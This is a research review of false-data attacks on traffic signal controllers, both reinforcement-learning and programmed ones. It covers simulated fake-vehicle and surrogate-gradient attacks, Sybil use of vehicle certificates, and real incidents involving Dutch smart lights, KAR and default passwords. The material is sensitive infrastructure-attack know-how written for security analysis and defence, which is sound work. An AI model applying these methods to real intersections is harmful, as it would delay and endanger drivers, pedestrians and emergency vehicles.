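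A different attacker could exceed 62.5%. The reward discouraged the agent from adding fakes, so the agent may have caused less delay than it would have without that restraint. PPO can also converge on a policy that is good but not optimal.

The percentage has to be compared with results from simpler attackers on the same budget to show that the attacker needed to learn. One could always fill the same approach with fake vehicles, and another could choose at random. A fixed rule gave Qu and colleagues' colluding drivers most of their saving, and one might do well here too.

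To measure how much cooperative perception added to the danger, researchers would have to run the same attack, with the same number of identities, on a signal that uses shared detections and on one that uses only self-reports. The toy intersection suggests that the added danger would depend on the share of vehicles with radios. When that share is low, a few identities can already easily mislead a signal that uses only self-reports.

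### Other controllers and honest observers

The 62.5% result concerns one learned signal. Stern and Kiani tested another type, a deep Q-network, at four simulated intersections in Hennepin County, Minnesota. Its performance also worsened as false data increased. They altered the counts by adding random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In one test the average was 0.11, so about 46% of the numbers were negative. A fake CAV can't subtract real cars, so the experiment shows that false counts can mislead this signal too, but not how well it would withstand invented detections.

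Max pressure might have a weakness that the toy controller doesn't, because it also counts the vehicles beyond the intersection. In the example from the first section, the side road went first because its pressure was 10 and the main road's was 9. If a fake CAV reports two vehicles on the exit road for side-road traffic, the side road's pressure falls to 8 and the main road goes first. An attacker who can only add vehicles could therefore take a green away from one road without adding any to the competing queue. The fake vehicles would have to be on an exit road, where a fake CAV that reports many detections could place several at once.

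The fake CAV's movement is another difficulty. The attacker can select an approach at each decision, and Li and colleagues' list of actions does not limit which approach can follow which. If the policy chose the north and then the east a few seconds later, the same CAV would seem to jump between roads. To avoid this, the attacker would have to keep to one approach for a while, leave the CAV somewhere with a believable view of both roads, or use a second identity. Each of these could make the attack weaker or harder to carry out. At the toy intersection, keeping to the north weakens the attack only a little, but the best target at a busy junction may change with every phase.

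Li and colleagues' attacker sends falsified detections, so the attack also depends on the receiver accepting a CAV's finished list of what it has detected. The 2022 lidar simulation pooled laser returns instead, so an attacker would have had to fabricate returns that matched the shape of the road and hid whatever stood behind each fake car.

It is also unclear how well the attack works when honest vehicles can see the same stretch of road. An honest CAV beside the six invented vehicles on the north side would detect an empty road, and a signal that compared the two reports could detect the conflict. But sensor coverage may be patchy, as it was in the 2022 simulation. The attacker would do best to put the fake vehicles where no honest sensor can see, which may not be where they cause the most delay.

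To find such places, the attacker would need to know where the honest CAVs are and what they can detect, in addition to the traffic data that Li and colleagues' agent already receives. Even that traffic data could be hard to collect, because someone with a radio could pick up the detections that CAVs broadcast but not those that a roadside sensor sends to the signal by cable. An attacker on the north approach of the toy intersection might not know that nine cars were waiting on the east, and would have to guess whether six fakes were enough.

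## 2026: how much an attacker needs to know

In October 2026, Saleh and colleagues attacked the learned signal at a simulated Cologne intersection with false reports on a single approach and varied what the attacker knew. An attacker who always reported the longest queue the budget allowed caused about as much waiting as one who could read the signal's neural network. The researchers concluded that the weakness lies in the reporting channel and that the attacker's sophistication hardly matters. This holds for the attack they studied, but its rules gave a skilled attacker few decisions to make.

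### An attacker who sees one approach

The attacker sees only four of the 16 inputs to the Cologne policy: the queue length and first-vehicle wait for each of the two lanes on the north approach. It also knows which of the eight phases the signal is running. Saleh and colleagues assume that the attacker receives the phase directly, because the lights on one approach don't always show which phase is active.

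The attacker first trains a surrogate model, a small neural network that predicts the signal's next phase from the four numbers. For training data, the attacker records those numbers and the phase the signal then chose during two simulation runs with no false reports. On data not used in training, the surrogate is right 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a surrogate given all 16 numbers.

At each decision, the attacker looks for a false report that would make the signal abandon the phase it would otherwise choose:

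$$\max_{\delta \in C}\ -\log \hat\pi\big(a^{\mathrm{cl}} \mid o_K+\delta\big)$$

Here $o_K$ is the attacker's view, with the 12 hidden numbers set to zero, and $\delta$ is what the attacker adds. $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate's probability for a phase, and $a^{\mathrm{cl}}$ is its most probable phase on unaltered data. The objective is 0.36 when that phase has a probability of 0.7, and it rises to 2.30 if fake vehicles lower the probability to 0.1. A selfish variant instead maximizes the total probability of the phases that serve the attacker's own approach.

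The constraint set $C$ defines which changes count as realizable:

$$C=\{\delta : 0\le\delta_1,\delta_2\le\varepsilon,\quad \delta_3=\dots=\delta_{16}=0\}$$

The first two entries, which can't be negative, are added to the two north queues. The other 14 numbers stay the same. On the controller's 40-vehicle scale, $\varepsilon$ = 0.25 allows ten fake vehicles per lane and $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 allows twenty. The attacker also leaves the north's reported waits unchanged. Saleh and colleagues expect that falsifying those too would strengthen the attack, but they did not test it.

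The attacker solves the problem with projected gradient ascent, which repeats the gradient-sign step from the 2021 attacks. In each of ten rounds, the method moves both additions by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the objective, then resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. With ten fake vehicles per lane, each step is worth 1.5 vehicles. An addition reaches its cap in the seventh round if the gradient keeps pointing upwards, and stays at zero if the gradient points downwards from the start. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that the search just fills both queues to the cap.

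### What the knowledge was worth

The researchers ran each attack on eight random versions of the same traffic and measured the average accumulated waiting time of all vehicles in the network.

| Attack on the north approach | What the attacker uses | Average wait, 10 fakes per lane | Average wait, 20 fakes per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random inflation | Nothing | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
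| Surrogate, gradient ascent | Own approach and phase | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Surrogate, gradient ascent | All approaches and phase | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Surrogate, saliency rule | Own approach and phase | 15.2 s | 27.7 s |
| Surrogate, critical steps only | Own approach and phase | 5.2 s | 5.3 s |
| Always the maximum | Nothing | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

Seeing the whole intersection made little difference. The researchers used 16 versions of the traffic to test whether the two gradient-ascent attackers were equivalent to within 2 seconds. The attacker with the narrow view was 1.5 seconds weaker at the smaller budget and 1.2 seconds stronger at the larger one. Both confidence intervals extended past 2 seconds, so the researchers call the attackers comparable rather than equivalent.

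Using the surrogate better also made little difference. The saliency rule, modelled on Liu and colleagues' work on false trajectories, did about as well as gradient ascent. The critical-step rule, modelled on the 2024 attack by Ren and colleagues, had no measurable effect. It attacks only when the choice of phase is close according to the surrogate, which happened at about 4% of decisions, or 14 an hour. Saleh and colleagues note that the rule's threshold would need retuning for this controller, so the result doesn't show whether timed attacks can work. At the toy intersection, the close decisions were also the ones that mattered least, which may be a further difficulty for timed attacks.

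In a separate test with ten versions of the traffic and ten fake vehicles per lane, the researchers added white-box attackers, who used the real controller's gradients. The average wait was 5.2 seconds without an attack and 16.4 seconds with the surrogate attack. A white-box attacker who could still only inflate the north queues raised it to 17.0 seconds. The wait reached 56.4 seconds when the white-box attacker could raise or lower any of the 16 numbers, which no sender on the north approach could do. This was the only attack that made the wait longer than the 38.9 seconds of a fixed-time plan.

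Random inflation raised waiting by 85% at the smaller budget and tripled it at the larger one, although Saleh and colleagues describe it as a failure. It may have done less damage than the other attacks mostly because it used fewer fake vehicles. If the number added to each lane was drawn uniformly between zero and the cap, a cap of twenty would add ten per lane on average. With that cap, random inflation caused a wait of 16.2 seconds, compared with 15.4 seconds for the surrogate and 17.5 for the maximum rule, both with a cap of ten. If this explanation is right, an attacker who adds enough fake vehicles loses little by choosing the numbers at random.

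### Where the extra waiting falls

The false reports hurt drivers on the other roads. With ten fake vehicles per lane and the surrogate, the average wait on the north approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. (The network average also includes vehicles outside the eight controlled lanes, so it can be higher than both figures.)

The difference comes from how the signal divided the green time. The north approach's share rose from 46% without an attack to 66% with ten fakes per lane and 72% with twenty. That left 54%, 34% and 28% for the phases that exclude the north.

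The false reports made the signal change phase less often, so extra switching does not explain the delay. Without an attack, the signal changed phase at 82% of decisions. Each change takes 3 of the 10 seconds between decisions, so the lights were yellow about 25% of the time. With twenty fake cars per lane, the signal changed phase at only 42% of decisions, and the lights were yellow 13% of the time. The signal gave too much of the time it saved to a road with few real cars.

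A controller that used only queue lengths could have done much worse. At the toy intersection, an attacker who reported ten fake vehicles on the north road at every decision would keep the light green there forever. The Cologne policy also uses how long the first car in each lane has waited, which the attacker does not falsify. As the real waits on the other roads grow, the policy probably gives those roads back some of the green time.

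Saleh and colleagues argue that the surrogate is still useful because it lets the attacker choose between a disruptive and a selfish aim. However, they publish only one set of waits for the two sides, not separate results for each aim. In their comparison, every attack that caused real delay produced the same kind of split between the sides. Random inflation was the most useful to a selfish driver, cutting the north's wait to 1.1 seconds. The maximum rule left it almost unchanged at 2.1 seconds, possibly because equally long fake queues in both lanes hide which lane contains the real cars.

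### Retrained signals and different traffic

Training involves chance, so one bad result could come from one unlucky policy. Saleh and colleagues therefore trained five more controllers by the same method, and the surrogate attack harmed them all. With ten fakes per lane, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and the attacked controllers ranged from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds. (The paper's limitations section still lists this test as future work, although the results section reports it.)

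All five retrained controllers held up better than the one in the main experiment, where the wait was 15.4 seconds. The attack added about 10 seconds there, but an average of 6.5 seconds for the retrained controllers. That average is a better guide to the attack's effect on signals of this kind.

The attack also worked when the researchers scaled all traffic up or down by a fifth:

| Traffic relative to normal | No attack | 10 fakes per lane | 20 fakes per lane |
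|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.9 s | 10.8 s | 20.9 s |
| 100% | 5.3 s | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| 120% | 8.3 s | 17.4 s | 26.3 s |

Twenty fakes per lane added 18 seconds to waits in both light and heavy traffic. This made waits 7.1 times their normal level in light traffic but only 3.2 times in heavy traffic, because normal waits were longer there.

Scaling all traffic equally keeps each road's share the same, so it doesn't show how the result depends on the attacker's position. The north approach already had nearly half the green time before the attack. A fake queue on a quieter side road could shift more green time away from the other roads and might hold up more cars, as on the toy intersection's quieter north approach.

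### Random false counts in Minnesota

In a March 2026 study, Stern and Kiani tested an even less methodical attacker. They simulated peak and off-peak traffic at four Hennepin County signals. Each signal had its own deep Q-network, which read counts of arriving and departing vehicles. To falsify the counts, they drew a number from a bell curve with an average between 1 and 5, removed any minus sign, and added the result to the counts for one randomly chosen phase.

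Each level of attack was run ten times, for 45 simulated minutes. The number of stopped vehicles rose as the false counts grew. Some of the false counts must have been on roads that should have had a green light anyway, so an attacker can do harm without choosing a consistent target.

The size of that harm is harder to judge because the researchers published graphs without percentages. The off-peak test gives clearer evidence than the peak test, because no controller could keep up with peak demand even without an attack. The networks trained for only 2,000 decisions, compared with 100,000 for the Cologne signal, and a lightly trained policy may be easier to disrupt. Although the study is about connected vehicles, its attack model alters data from roadside detectors.

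Fixed-time control performed the same at every level of attack because it doesn't use the counts. Stern calls such signals "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity" in *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an article from the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation. That is true of this attack, but engineers still have to base a fixed plan on measured traffic. *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (2016) considers an attacker who falsifies those measurements. A plan calculated from false data could cause delay every day until someone revised it.

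### Is the attacker's skill irrelevant?

In the Cologne experiment, skill could make very little difference because the attacker could only increase two numbers. Ignoring intermediate amounts, there were four possible reports: the maximum number of fake vehicles in neither lane, in one lane, in the other, or in both. An attacker who knows that long queues attract a green light can choose to fill both lanes without using a surrogate model. Saleh and colleagues call the maximum rule a zero-knowledge attack, but it relies on that one general fact about traffic signals.

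Attackers in other settings can also use a general fact of this sort instead of a copy of the target. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams of learned agents in 22 simulated tasks, including warehouse work and combat games. Their attacker relied on teammates needing a consistent picture of their surroundings. It learned to predict each agent's observations from those of the others, then made small changes that made those predictions wrong. In several tasks this did at least as much damage as an attack based on an imitation of the agents' policy.

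A skilled attacker could exceed the white-box result of 17.0 seconds from the north approach, because the white-box attacker chose each report only for its effect on the next decision and ignored how queues would develop afterwards. The maximum rule, which needs no gradients, averaged 17.5 seconds in the main experiment. The two results come from different versions of the traffic, but they provide no evidence that the white-box attack was the best possible.

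In principle, a learned attacker can do better than these one-step methods. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, treat the choice of false observations as a decision problem in its own right. If the true state is $s$ and the attacker shows the controller $\hat s$ instead, the chance that the next state is $s'$ is

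$$\hat p(s' \mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

The controller's policy $\pi$ chooses an action based on the false state, but the next true state depends on that action and the current true state. As long as the policy is frozen, the attacker's problem is the same kind of Markov decision process that the earlier learned attackers faced. Under mild conditions, an optimal attack exists among those that use only the permitted changes.

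Zhang and colleagues approximated that solution with reinforcement learning, without using the target's gradients. Their learned attacker made two simulated walking robots walk backwards, whereas a strong earlier attack had made them stop. But the theory assumes the attacker sees the true state, so it guarantees less for an attacker who sees only one approach to the intersection.

An attacker who knows the policy can also do less damage than one who doesn't, if the informed attacker pursues the wrong objective. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defence, also measured how undefended signals perform under attack. This group is different from the Purdue team behind the fake automated vehicle. They tested two learned controllers on five traffic datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou, with changes that could raise or lower any input. One attacker added uniform random noise. Two others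 could query the policy and chose changes of the same maximum size, one to alter the policy's action as much as possible and the other to reach the worst estimated value.

In nine of the ten pairings of controller and traffic, random noise produced the longest average journeys at both strengths tested. In one Hangzhou case, journeys averaged 971 seconds with random noise, compared with 752 and 507 seconds with the two informed attacks. An ideal informed attacker would do at least as well as random noise, because it could always choose the same changes. These two did worse because they aimed to change an action or lower the estimate of its value, which doesn't necessarily lengthen journeys. The result is therefore better evidence of poorly chosen objectives than of how much knowledge helps an attacker.

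In Cologne, both attackers had the controller's gradients, so the increase from 17.0 to 56.4 seconds came from the wider range of permitted changes. Without a test of an uninformed attacker who could also change all 16 numbers, it is impossible to tell how much of the 56.4 seconds required the gradients.

The claim that the exposed weakness is the channel and not the policy also has a problem. The same attack did quite different amounts of harm to controllers trained by the same method. It added between 4 and 5 seconds of waiting with the most resistant of the five retrained controllers, less than half the increase with the controller in the main experiment. The policy therefore affects how much harm the attack does, even though the channel makes the attack possible. The researchers also didn't attack a programmed adaptive controller at the same intersection, so how much the learned policy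 added to the harm is unknown.

### When learning should help

Learning should be more useful when the best change isn't always an increase. If an attacker can raise or lower 16 numbers, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of maximum-size changes, compared with four in the Cologne attack, so a simple rule is much less likely to find the best one.

False vehicles can create that kind of choice without erasing anything. In the attack on I-SIG by Wu and colleagues, a false moving vehicle could shorten the estimated queue. In the attack by Irfan and colleagues on a different controller, false moving vehicles could lower an approach's average wait and make it lose the green light. An attacker who always reported the maximum number of moving vehicles to that controller could end up helping the traffic they meant to delay.

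Learning also helps when attackers compete with each other. In the study by Qu and colleagues, trained drivers did better than those following the always-ten rule in all five random samples of colluders. Training helped most when each driver could claim only a few vehicles. In one sample, the average wait was 14.83 seconds with honest reports, 15.07 seconds when every colluder always claimed to be two vehicles, and 10.37 seconds when trained colluders could claim up to two. When the limit was five, trained colluders and those who always claimed five both waited 4.87 seconds.

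Trained colluders could also claim to be zero vehicles, which let one driver give way to another. The maximum rule does not allow this. In Cologne, the single attacker on one approach had nobody to give way to. Even among the colluders, though, random claims between zero and ten cut the average wait to 3.11 seconds, achieving 86% of the saving from training.

Knowing the queue lengths also reduces the number of fake vehicles an attacker needs. At the toy intersection, with four cars on the north and nine on the east, an attacker who can fake up to 20 vehicles and always reports the maximum uses all 20 to win the first green. An attacker who can see the east queue needs only six, which saves 14 identities if each fake needs its own. When Huang and colleagues attacked I-SIG, they had already learned from their surrogate model that arrival times mattered, and a single false late arrival did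 nearly as much harm as several false vehicles that only raised the count.

The Cologne surrogate reduced attacks much less, attacking at 77% of decisions where the maximum rule attacked at every one. With ten fake vehicles per lane, it caused 83% as much added waiting as the maximum rule, so the harm per attacked decision was almost the same. Li and colleagues at Purdue did penalize their learned attacker for each fake vehicle, but only a comparison with a fixed rule using the same number of fake vehicles would show how much the learning contributed.

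An attacker who has to avoid detection has an even harder problem, because each report must be consistent with the ones before it. The maximum rule keeps at least ten vehicles in each north lane however long the light stays green, which real traffic would rarely do. The surrogate could look even stranger when it pauses its attack, because up to ten vehicles disappear from each lane within 10 seconds, far more than could drive away in that time. An attacker trained with a penalty for such jumps could learn to build up its fake queues gradually and let them clear on green, but the Cologne attackers had no detector to avoid.

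## How far the simulated results apply to real streets

All the attacks on learned signals described so far were run in traffic simulators, and apparently no one has published an attempt on signal hardware or at a working intersection. Chen and colleagues ruled out real vehicles on ethical grounds in 2018, and a successful attack would delay people who never agreed to take part. How much the results matter outside the simulator depends on how well the simulated attacker fits the limits of real radios and roads, and on whether any city runs such a signal.

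### Success rates, delay and baselines

Most studies of attacks on traffic signals report how much delay or waiting rose over a whole run. Researchers can measure an attack on an image classifier by the share of pictures the classifier mislabels, but a traffic signal has no single right phase at each step. An attack that changes the phase may add no delay, as in the toy intersection with nearly equal queues.

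Chen and colleagues reported a success rate, but it is a poor measure of harm because they counted an attack as successful in any traffic snapshot where total delay rose at all. Against I-SIG's default two-stage planning, the best false arrival time succeeded in 99.9% of snapshots and raised delay by 68.1%. Against five-stage planning, it succeeded in 96.4% of snapshots but raised delay by only 11.5%. When only a quarter of vehicles had radios, the same kind of report succeeded less often against five-stage planning, in 82% of snapshots, but raised delay by 17%.

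*Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) describes an early attack on learned signals, in which Sybil vehicles appear at three intersections in SUMO at different rates. The analysis excludes the Sybil vehicles' own waiting times, which would inflate the measured delay.

The table sets out the main studies that later sections of the literature build on or compare themselves with.

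| Study | Target | Attacker sees | Attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2018 | I-SIG, programmed, in VISSIM | All vehicle messages, the code and the settings | One false trajectory per planning decision | Total delay up 66.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | I-SIG, programmed | Vehicle messages and signal timing, not the code | One false trajectory per planning decision | Total delay up 19% |
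| Haydari and colleagues, 2021 | Learned signals, in SUMO | The controller's whole input, with or without its parameters | Small changes to any input | Total waiting up about tenfold at one intersection |
| Qu and colleagues, 2021 | Several learned signals, in SUMO | The traffic situation, shared within the group | 30 drivers, each posing as up to ten vehicles | Average wait of all drivers up 56% |
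| Irfan and colleagues, 2022 | Programmed waiting-time rule, in SUMO | Vehicles per approach, phase and time left | At most two new fake vehicles per step | Waiting well above normal, shown in graphs |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | I-SIG, programmed | Vehicle messages | Up to eight real vehicles | Total delay up 77% |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Learned signal with shared detections | The controller's whole input | One fake automated vehicle and its detections | Average delay up 62.5% |
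| Stern and Kiani, 2026 | Four learned signals, in SUMO | Nothing | Random additions to the counts for one phase | More stopped vehicles, shown in graphs |
| Saleh and colleagues, 2026 | Learned signal, in SUMO | One approach and the current phase | Up to ten fake vehicles in each of two lanes | Average wait up from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds |

The last column is not a reliable way to rank the attacks, because a percentage increase depends on how long drivers waited before the attack. The rows for Qu and for Saleh both concern waiting time at learned signals. The Cologne attack raised the average wait by about 190%, while colluding drivers in the Monaco network raised it by 56%. But the increase in seconds was larger in Monaco, at 13.8 compared with 10.1 in Cologne, because drivers in Monaco already waited an average of 24.7 seconds without any false reports.

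Even the figures in seconds are only roughly comparable, because Saleh and colleagues average over the vehicles present in the network, some of which are still waiting. The attackers also had different aims, since the colluders caused congestion only as a side effect.

The choice of baseline can affect whether an attacked signal appears better or worse than the alternative, as well as the size of the difference. Chen and colleagues estimated that drivers were worse off with an attacked I-SIG than with no I-SIG. In the Cologne simulation, however, drivers waited 60% less at the attacked signal than under the fixed-time plan (15.4 seconds against 38.9). A city that replaced that plan with the learned signal would therefore reduce waiting times even under constant attack, although the reduction would be smaller compared with a better fixed plan or an actuated signal.

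### Radio range and believable movement

Vehicle radios reach only a few hundred metres. Chen and colleagues used a test intersection with arms about 300 metres long, close to that range. They assume that one attacking vehicle can disrupt one intersection, so a larger attack needs a group of vehicles spread along the road.

The range also restricts what a false vehicle can plausibly report. At the test intersection's limit of 40 mph, a car covers 300 metres in about 17 seconds. A false car at the edge of the map has to report a speed of about 15 mph to be due in 45 seconds, or about 5 mph to be due in 130 seconds, the latest arrival that I-SIG considers. Drivers go that slowly behind a queue, but rarely on an open road.

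A slow car also has to get closer to the stop line. At 15 mph it should be 67 metres nearer after ten seconds, so its expected arrival can't stay 45 seconds away. The 2018 attacker's successive reports need not form a path that a car could drive, and I-SIG's map check would still accept them. A stricter check would force the attacker to use earlier arrivals, which do less damage.

Long false queues are easier to fit on the road. At the spacing I-SIG assumes for queued vehicles, 20 fakes in a lane take up 131 metres. Radio range therefore doesn't rule out even the largest budget Saleh and colleagues tested, but a nearby intersection might. One approach in the 2018 simulation was only 220 metres long because another intersection was close by, which left room for about 33 vehicles per lane, including real ones.

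Irfan and colleagues modelled the movement of fake vehicles more carefully than most. Their fakes enter at the far end of an approach and obey the traffic rules. However, the simulation deletes fakes that brake hard, so they vanish from the controller's input on their way to a red light. A real attacker could instead keep a fake vehicle stopped at the line, where it would build up waiting time. This might lead the controller to give that approach a green light, the opposite of the effect that moving fakes can have.

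Some studies, including those by Saleh and colleagues and by Stern and Kiani, don't simulate the radio link. They add the false numbers directly to the controller's input, so no message arrives late or is blocked by a lorry. Lost messages may not protect a signal much, because vehicles repeat their reports so often. Still, an attacker parked at street level may miss some of the traffic that a receiver mounted above the junction can pick up, and would then choose false reports using incomplete information.

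Newer tools can simulate the radio link together with the traffic. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing automated vehicles. The framework injects false messages while the simulation runs, models their delivery, and lets the receiving vehicles react. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message, then sent an unaltered message about its new movement, which influenced a second vehicle. Similarly, a car near a traffic signal could brake for a nonexistent obstacle and accurately report its lower speed, and the signal might respond to that report. A study that edits only the controller's input can't show such effects.

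### Certificates, stolen credentials and revocation

Digital certificates are supposed to let receivers reject messages from outsiders. In the US design, the Security Credential Management System, an authority issues certificates to each vehicle's radio in advance. The radio signs every message with a matching secret key, and the receiver checks the signature before acting on it. Someone who has only a transmitter can't produce a valid signature or alter another car's message undetected.

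The attack on I-SIG gets past this because the attacker's car signs its false position with its own genuine certificate. Chen and colleagues compare tampering with the car's equipment to jailbreaking a smartphone, and argue that an owner with unlimited physical access to a car will always find a way to do it. They base this on experience with other in-vehicle computers and did not demonstrate it on a vehicle radio. Saleh and colleagues also allow for an attacker with compromised credentials.

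Certificates only partly limit Sybil attacks, because the system that issues them also has to protect privacy. A car that always signed with the same certificate would be easy to track. The US design therefore gives each car about 20 certificates that are valid in the same week, and the car switches among them. An ordinary receiver can't tell that two of them belong to the same car. If a compromised radio could use all 20 at once, it could pose as 20 cars, the total across both lanes in Saleh and colleagues' ten-per-lane attack. Secure hardware in the radio may prevent this. Where it doesn't, an attacker needs far fewer radios than fake vehicles, even if the signal ignores shared detections. Inventing one automated vehicle that reports many others then gives the attacker less of an advantage.

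The authority can revoke a radio that sends false reports by publishing a list entry that lets receivers recognize and reject all of that car's certificates. Before this takes effect, somebody has to notice the false reports and gather enough evidence to identify the radio, and the updated list has to reach the roadside unit. An attack on a single rush hour could be over by then. Revocation is more useful against an attacker who comes back every day or needs weeks of practice, because each revoked radio has to be replaced.

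Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect vehicle certificates.

### Learning on a live signal

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and these would accumulate slowly on a real street. Qu, Tang and Ma estimate that 1,000 training episodes on real roads would take at least a year, or about three episodes a day. All 30 colluding drivers would have to keep taking part, and in the early episodes their reports would be close to random and might make their own journeys longer.

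Irfan and colleagues' agent seems to learn much faster. At one second per step, the 11 episodes before its results levelled off amount to about three hours of traffic, and all 100 episodes to about 28 hours. But these totals leave out the runs the researchers used to choose the discount factor and other settings by trial and error. The simulation also starts each episode from the same conditions, whereas on a real street the jam from one attempt would carry over into the next.

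Traffic also varies from day to day, so an attacker would struggle to tell whether a particular false report had worked. In Saleh and colleagues' simulations, the average wait under the ten-per-lane attack had a standard deviation between runs of 0.4 seconds with normal demand and 2.8 seconds with 20% more traffic. On a busy road, an attacker might have to repeat the same false report on several days to measure an effect of a few seconds, and would need a way to observe everyone's waits.

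An attacker can avoid most of this difficulty by practising on a surrogate model in a simulator. The attacker trains the surrogate by recording the traffic and the lights, which doesn't involve sending false reports that could be detected. However, the attack may work less well on the real signal than on the surrogate, and the studies that used surrogates did not measure this loss outside a simulator.

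The expense of live training is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon train an attacker like Li and colleagues' on a working intersection. But it is only weak evidence that the intersection is safe, because an attacker may not need training. In the Cologne simulation, always reporting the longest permitted queue did as much harm as the surrogate.

### What operates on the streets in late 2026

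Raphael Stern told CCAT that it is only a matter of time before learned controllers run real signals, and small trials have already taken place. In Salford, England, the company VivaCity began testing reinforcement-learning control at live junctions in 2020, using traffic data from its own roadside cameras. False vehicle messages would not affect a signal that relies only on cameras.

The signals with the best-documented use of vehicle messages follow programmed rules rather than a learned policy. I-SIG was field-tested in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, and Chen and colleagues knew of no other published design of its kind that had reached real roads by 2018. Studies of attacks on learned signals assume a trained policy that takes most of its input from vehicle reports, and no such signal appears to be in regular service. Stern and Kiani describe connectivity and automation as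 "still somewhat speculative technologies" and warn that results like theirs are only as valid as their assumptions about how people will adopt these technologies.

More intersections are getting radios that communicate with vehicles, but mostly for purposes other than timing the lights for ordinary traffic. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation set a target of equipping a quarter of signalized intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. Many intersections with radios only broadcast the signal's timing to approaching cars or give priority to buses and fire engines. A false report from an ordinary car can cause delay only if the controller uses such reports to decide when to give a green light.

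The Netherlands has done more of this on real streets than the US pilots have. An early report, NL Times' *Plans to install another 1,000 smart traffic lights in NL*, put the number of smart lights at about 800. These lights recognize approaching emergency vehicles, and some also respond to cyclists or other groups of road users. Many of the reports sent to the lights come from phones. According to IAPP's *Dutch AP requests infrastructure ministry curb use of smart traffic lights* (2024), the national privacy regulator wanted the ministry to curb the lights because they reportedly connect to drivers' phones and can track drivers' trips.

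If a signal accepts reports over the internet, the sender need not be within radio range, and the vehicle certificate system applies only if the designers build it, or something like it, into the phone service. Studies of short-range radio may therefore underestimate how easily someone could reach such a signal.

### Incidents that needed no learning

The Dutch internet-connected traffic lights have already accepted false reports. Researchers at the security company Zolder examined the lights and presented their work at the DEF CON hacker conference, according to Zolder's *Hacking the traffic light of the future*. Wesley Neelen, one of the researchers, posed remotely as a cyclist and turned real traffic lights green. NL Times' *Smart traffic lights can be manipulated* reports that the lights they examined did not check the sender's identity.

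This is the closest field evidence for the simulated attacks, because a live signal changed in response to a road user who did not exist. It provides little evidence of how much harm such attacks could do. The researchers obtained green lights for a single imaginary cyclist, and a fixed rule granted the request. They did not try to measure the delay that a sustained stream of requests would cause, which the simulations estimate.

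KAR, an older Dutch system, has a more serious flaw. The Netherlands has used this short-range radio system since 2005 to turn lights green for emergency vehicles. In 2024 the security researcher Alwin Peppels showed that he could exploit the flaw to change a light remotely. DutchNews' *Ready, steady, hack* (2024) says that tens of thousands of lights are vulnerable, although newer types, which work differently, are not. According to heise's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*, an attacker could work from a long distance and affect several junctions at once.

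NL Times' *Tens of thousands of Dutch traffic lights vulnerable to hackers* reports that only physical replacement will fix the flaw and that the work will last until at least 2030, 25 years after the system came into use. Operators could replace a faulty learned policy through a software update, but it would be harder to replace a radio or a message format that never allowed for authentication. The decisions cities make about the reporting channel may therefore outlast several generations of controllers.

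In April 2025, hackers exploited a weak password to make crosswalk buttons in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City, California, play fake messages imitating the voices of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Hernandez, in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*, used public records to show that Caltrans, the state transport department, had never changed the manufacturer's default passwords. SFist's *Now We Know How Hackers Reprogrammed Peninsula Crosswalks* (2025) summarized the same findings and called the hack amazingly simple. The hackers replaced audio files, and the reports do not describe any change to the lights. Caltrans turned off the audio while it dealt with the problem, leaving people who depend on spoken signals without them.

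Irfan and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which researchers exploited poor access control to connect to a traffic signal network by radio and lengthen or shorten the lights. An attacker with that access does not need to invent vehicles or work out how a policy will respond to them.

Chen and colleagues knew that roadside equipment often had weak credentials, but they deliberately left such weaknesses out because they assumed the next generation would fix them. The academic attacks therefore start from a signal that is better defended than many in use. False reports become attractive to attackers only once more direct routes are closed, and the incidents suggest that some operators still need to change their passwords. Operators therefore have reason to give false reports a lower priority today, but not to leave them out of the design of a controller that may run for 20 years.

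### What the law asks of operators

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. A controller designed to minimize delay does not clearly fall into this category.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The learned policies in these studies probably don't fulfil a safety function, because they choose among phases that are already safe to run, and separate hardware guards against conflicting greens. One of the Act's recitals, which help to interpret it, supports this reading by describing the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect people or the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure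 monitoring. The learned policies don't seem to fit this description, because a traffic signal can't function without something that picks the next green.

The part about failure and malfunction is more open to argument. Bad signal timing can endanger people even when no two greens conflict, because a jam can trap an ambulance and a queue can grow back onto a motorway where drivers don't expect it. But ordinary congestion creates the same dangers every day, and if such indirect harm were enough, nearly all traffic software would be a safety component.

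Whether a controller falls within the category probably depends on what else it does. There is a good case that a policy falls outside it if the policy only divides green time within limits set by other equipment. The case is much weaker if the policy also decides how long pedestrians get to cross or clears a path for ambulances. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but only for minor or supporting work such as narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. A controller that selects the phases itself would have trouble qualifying for this exemption.

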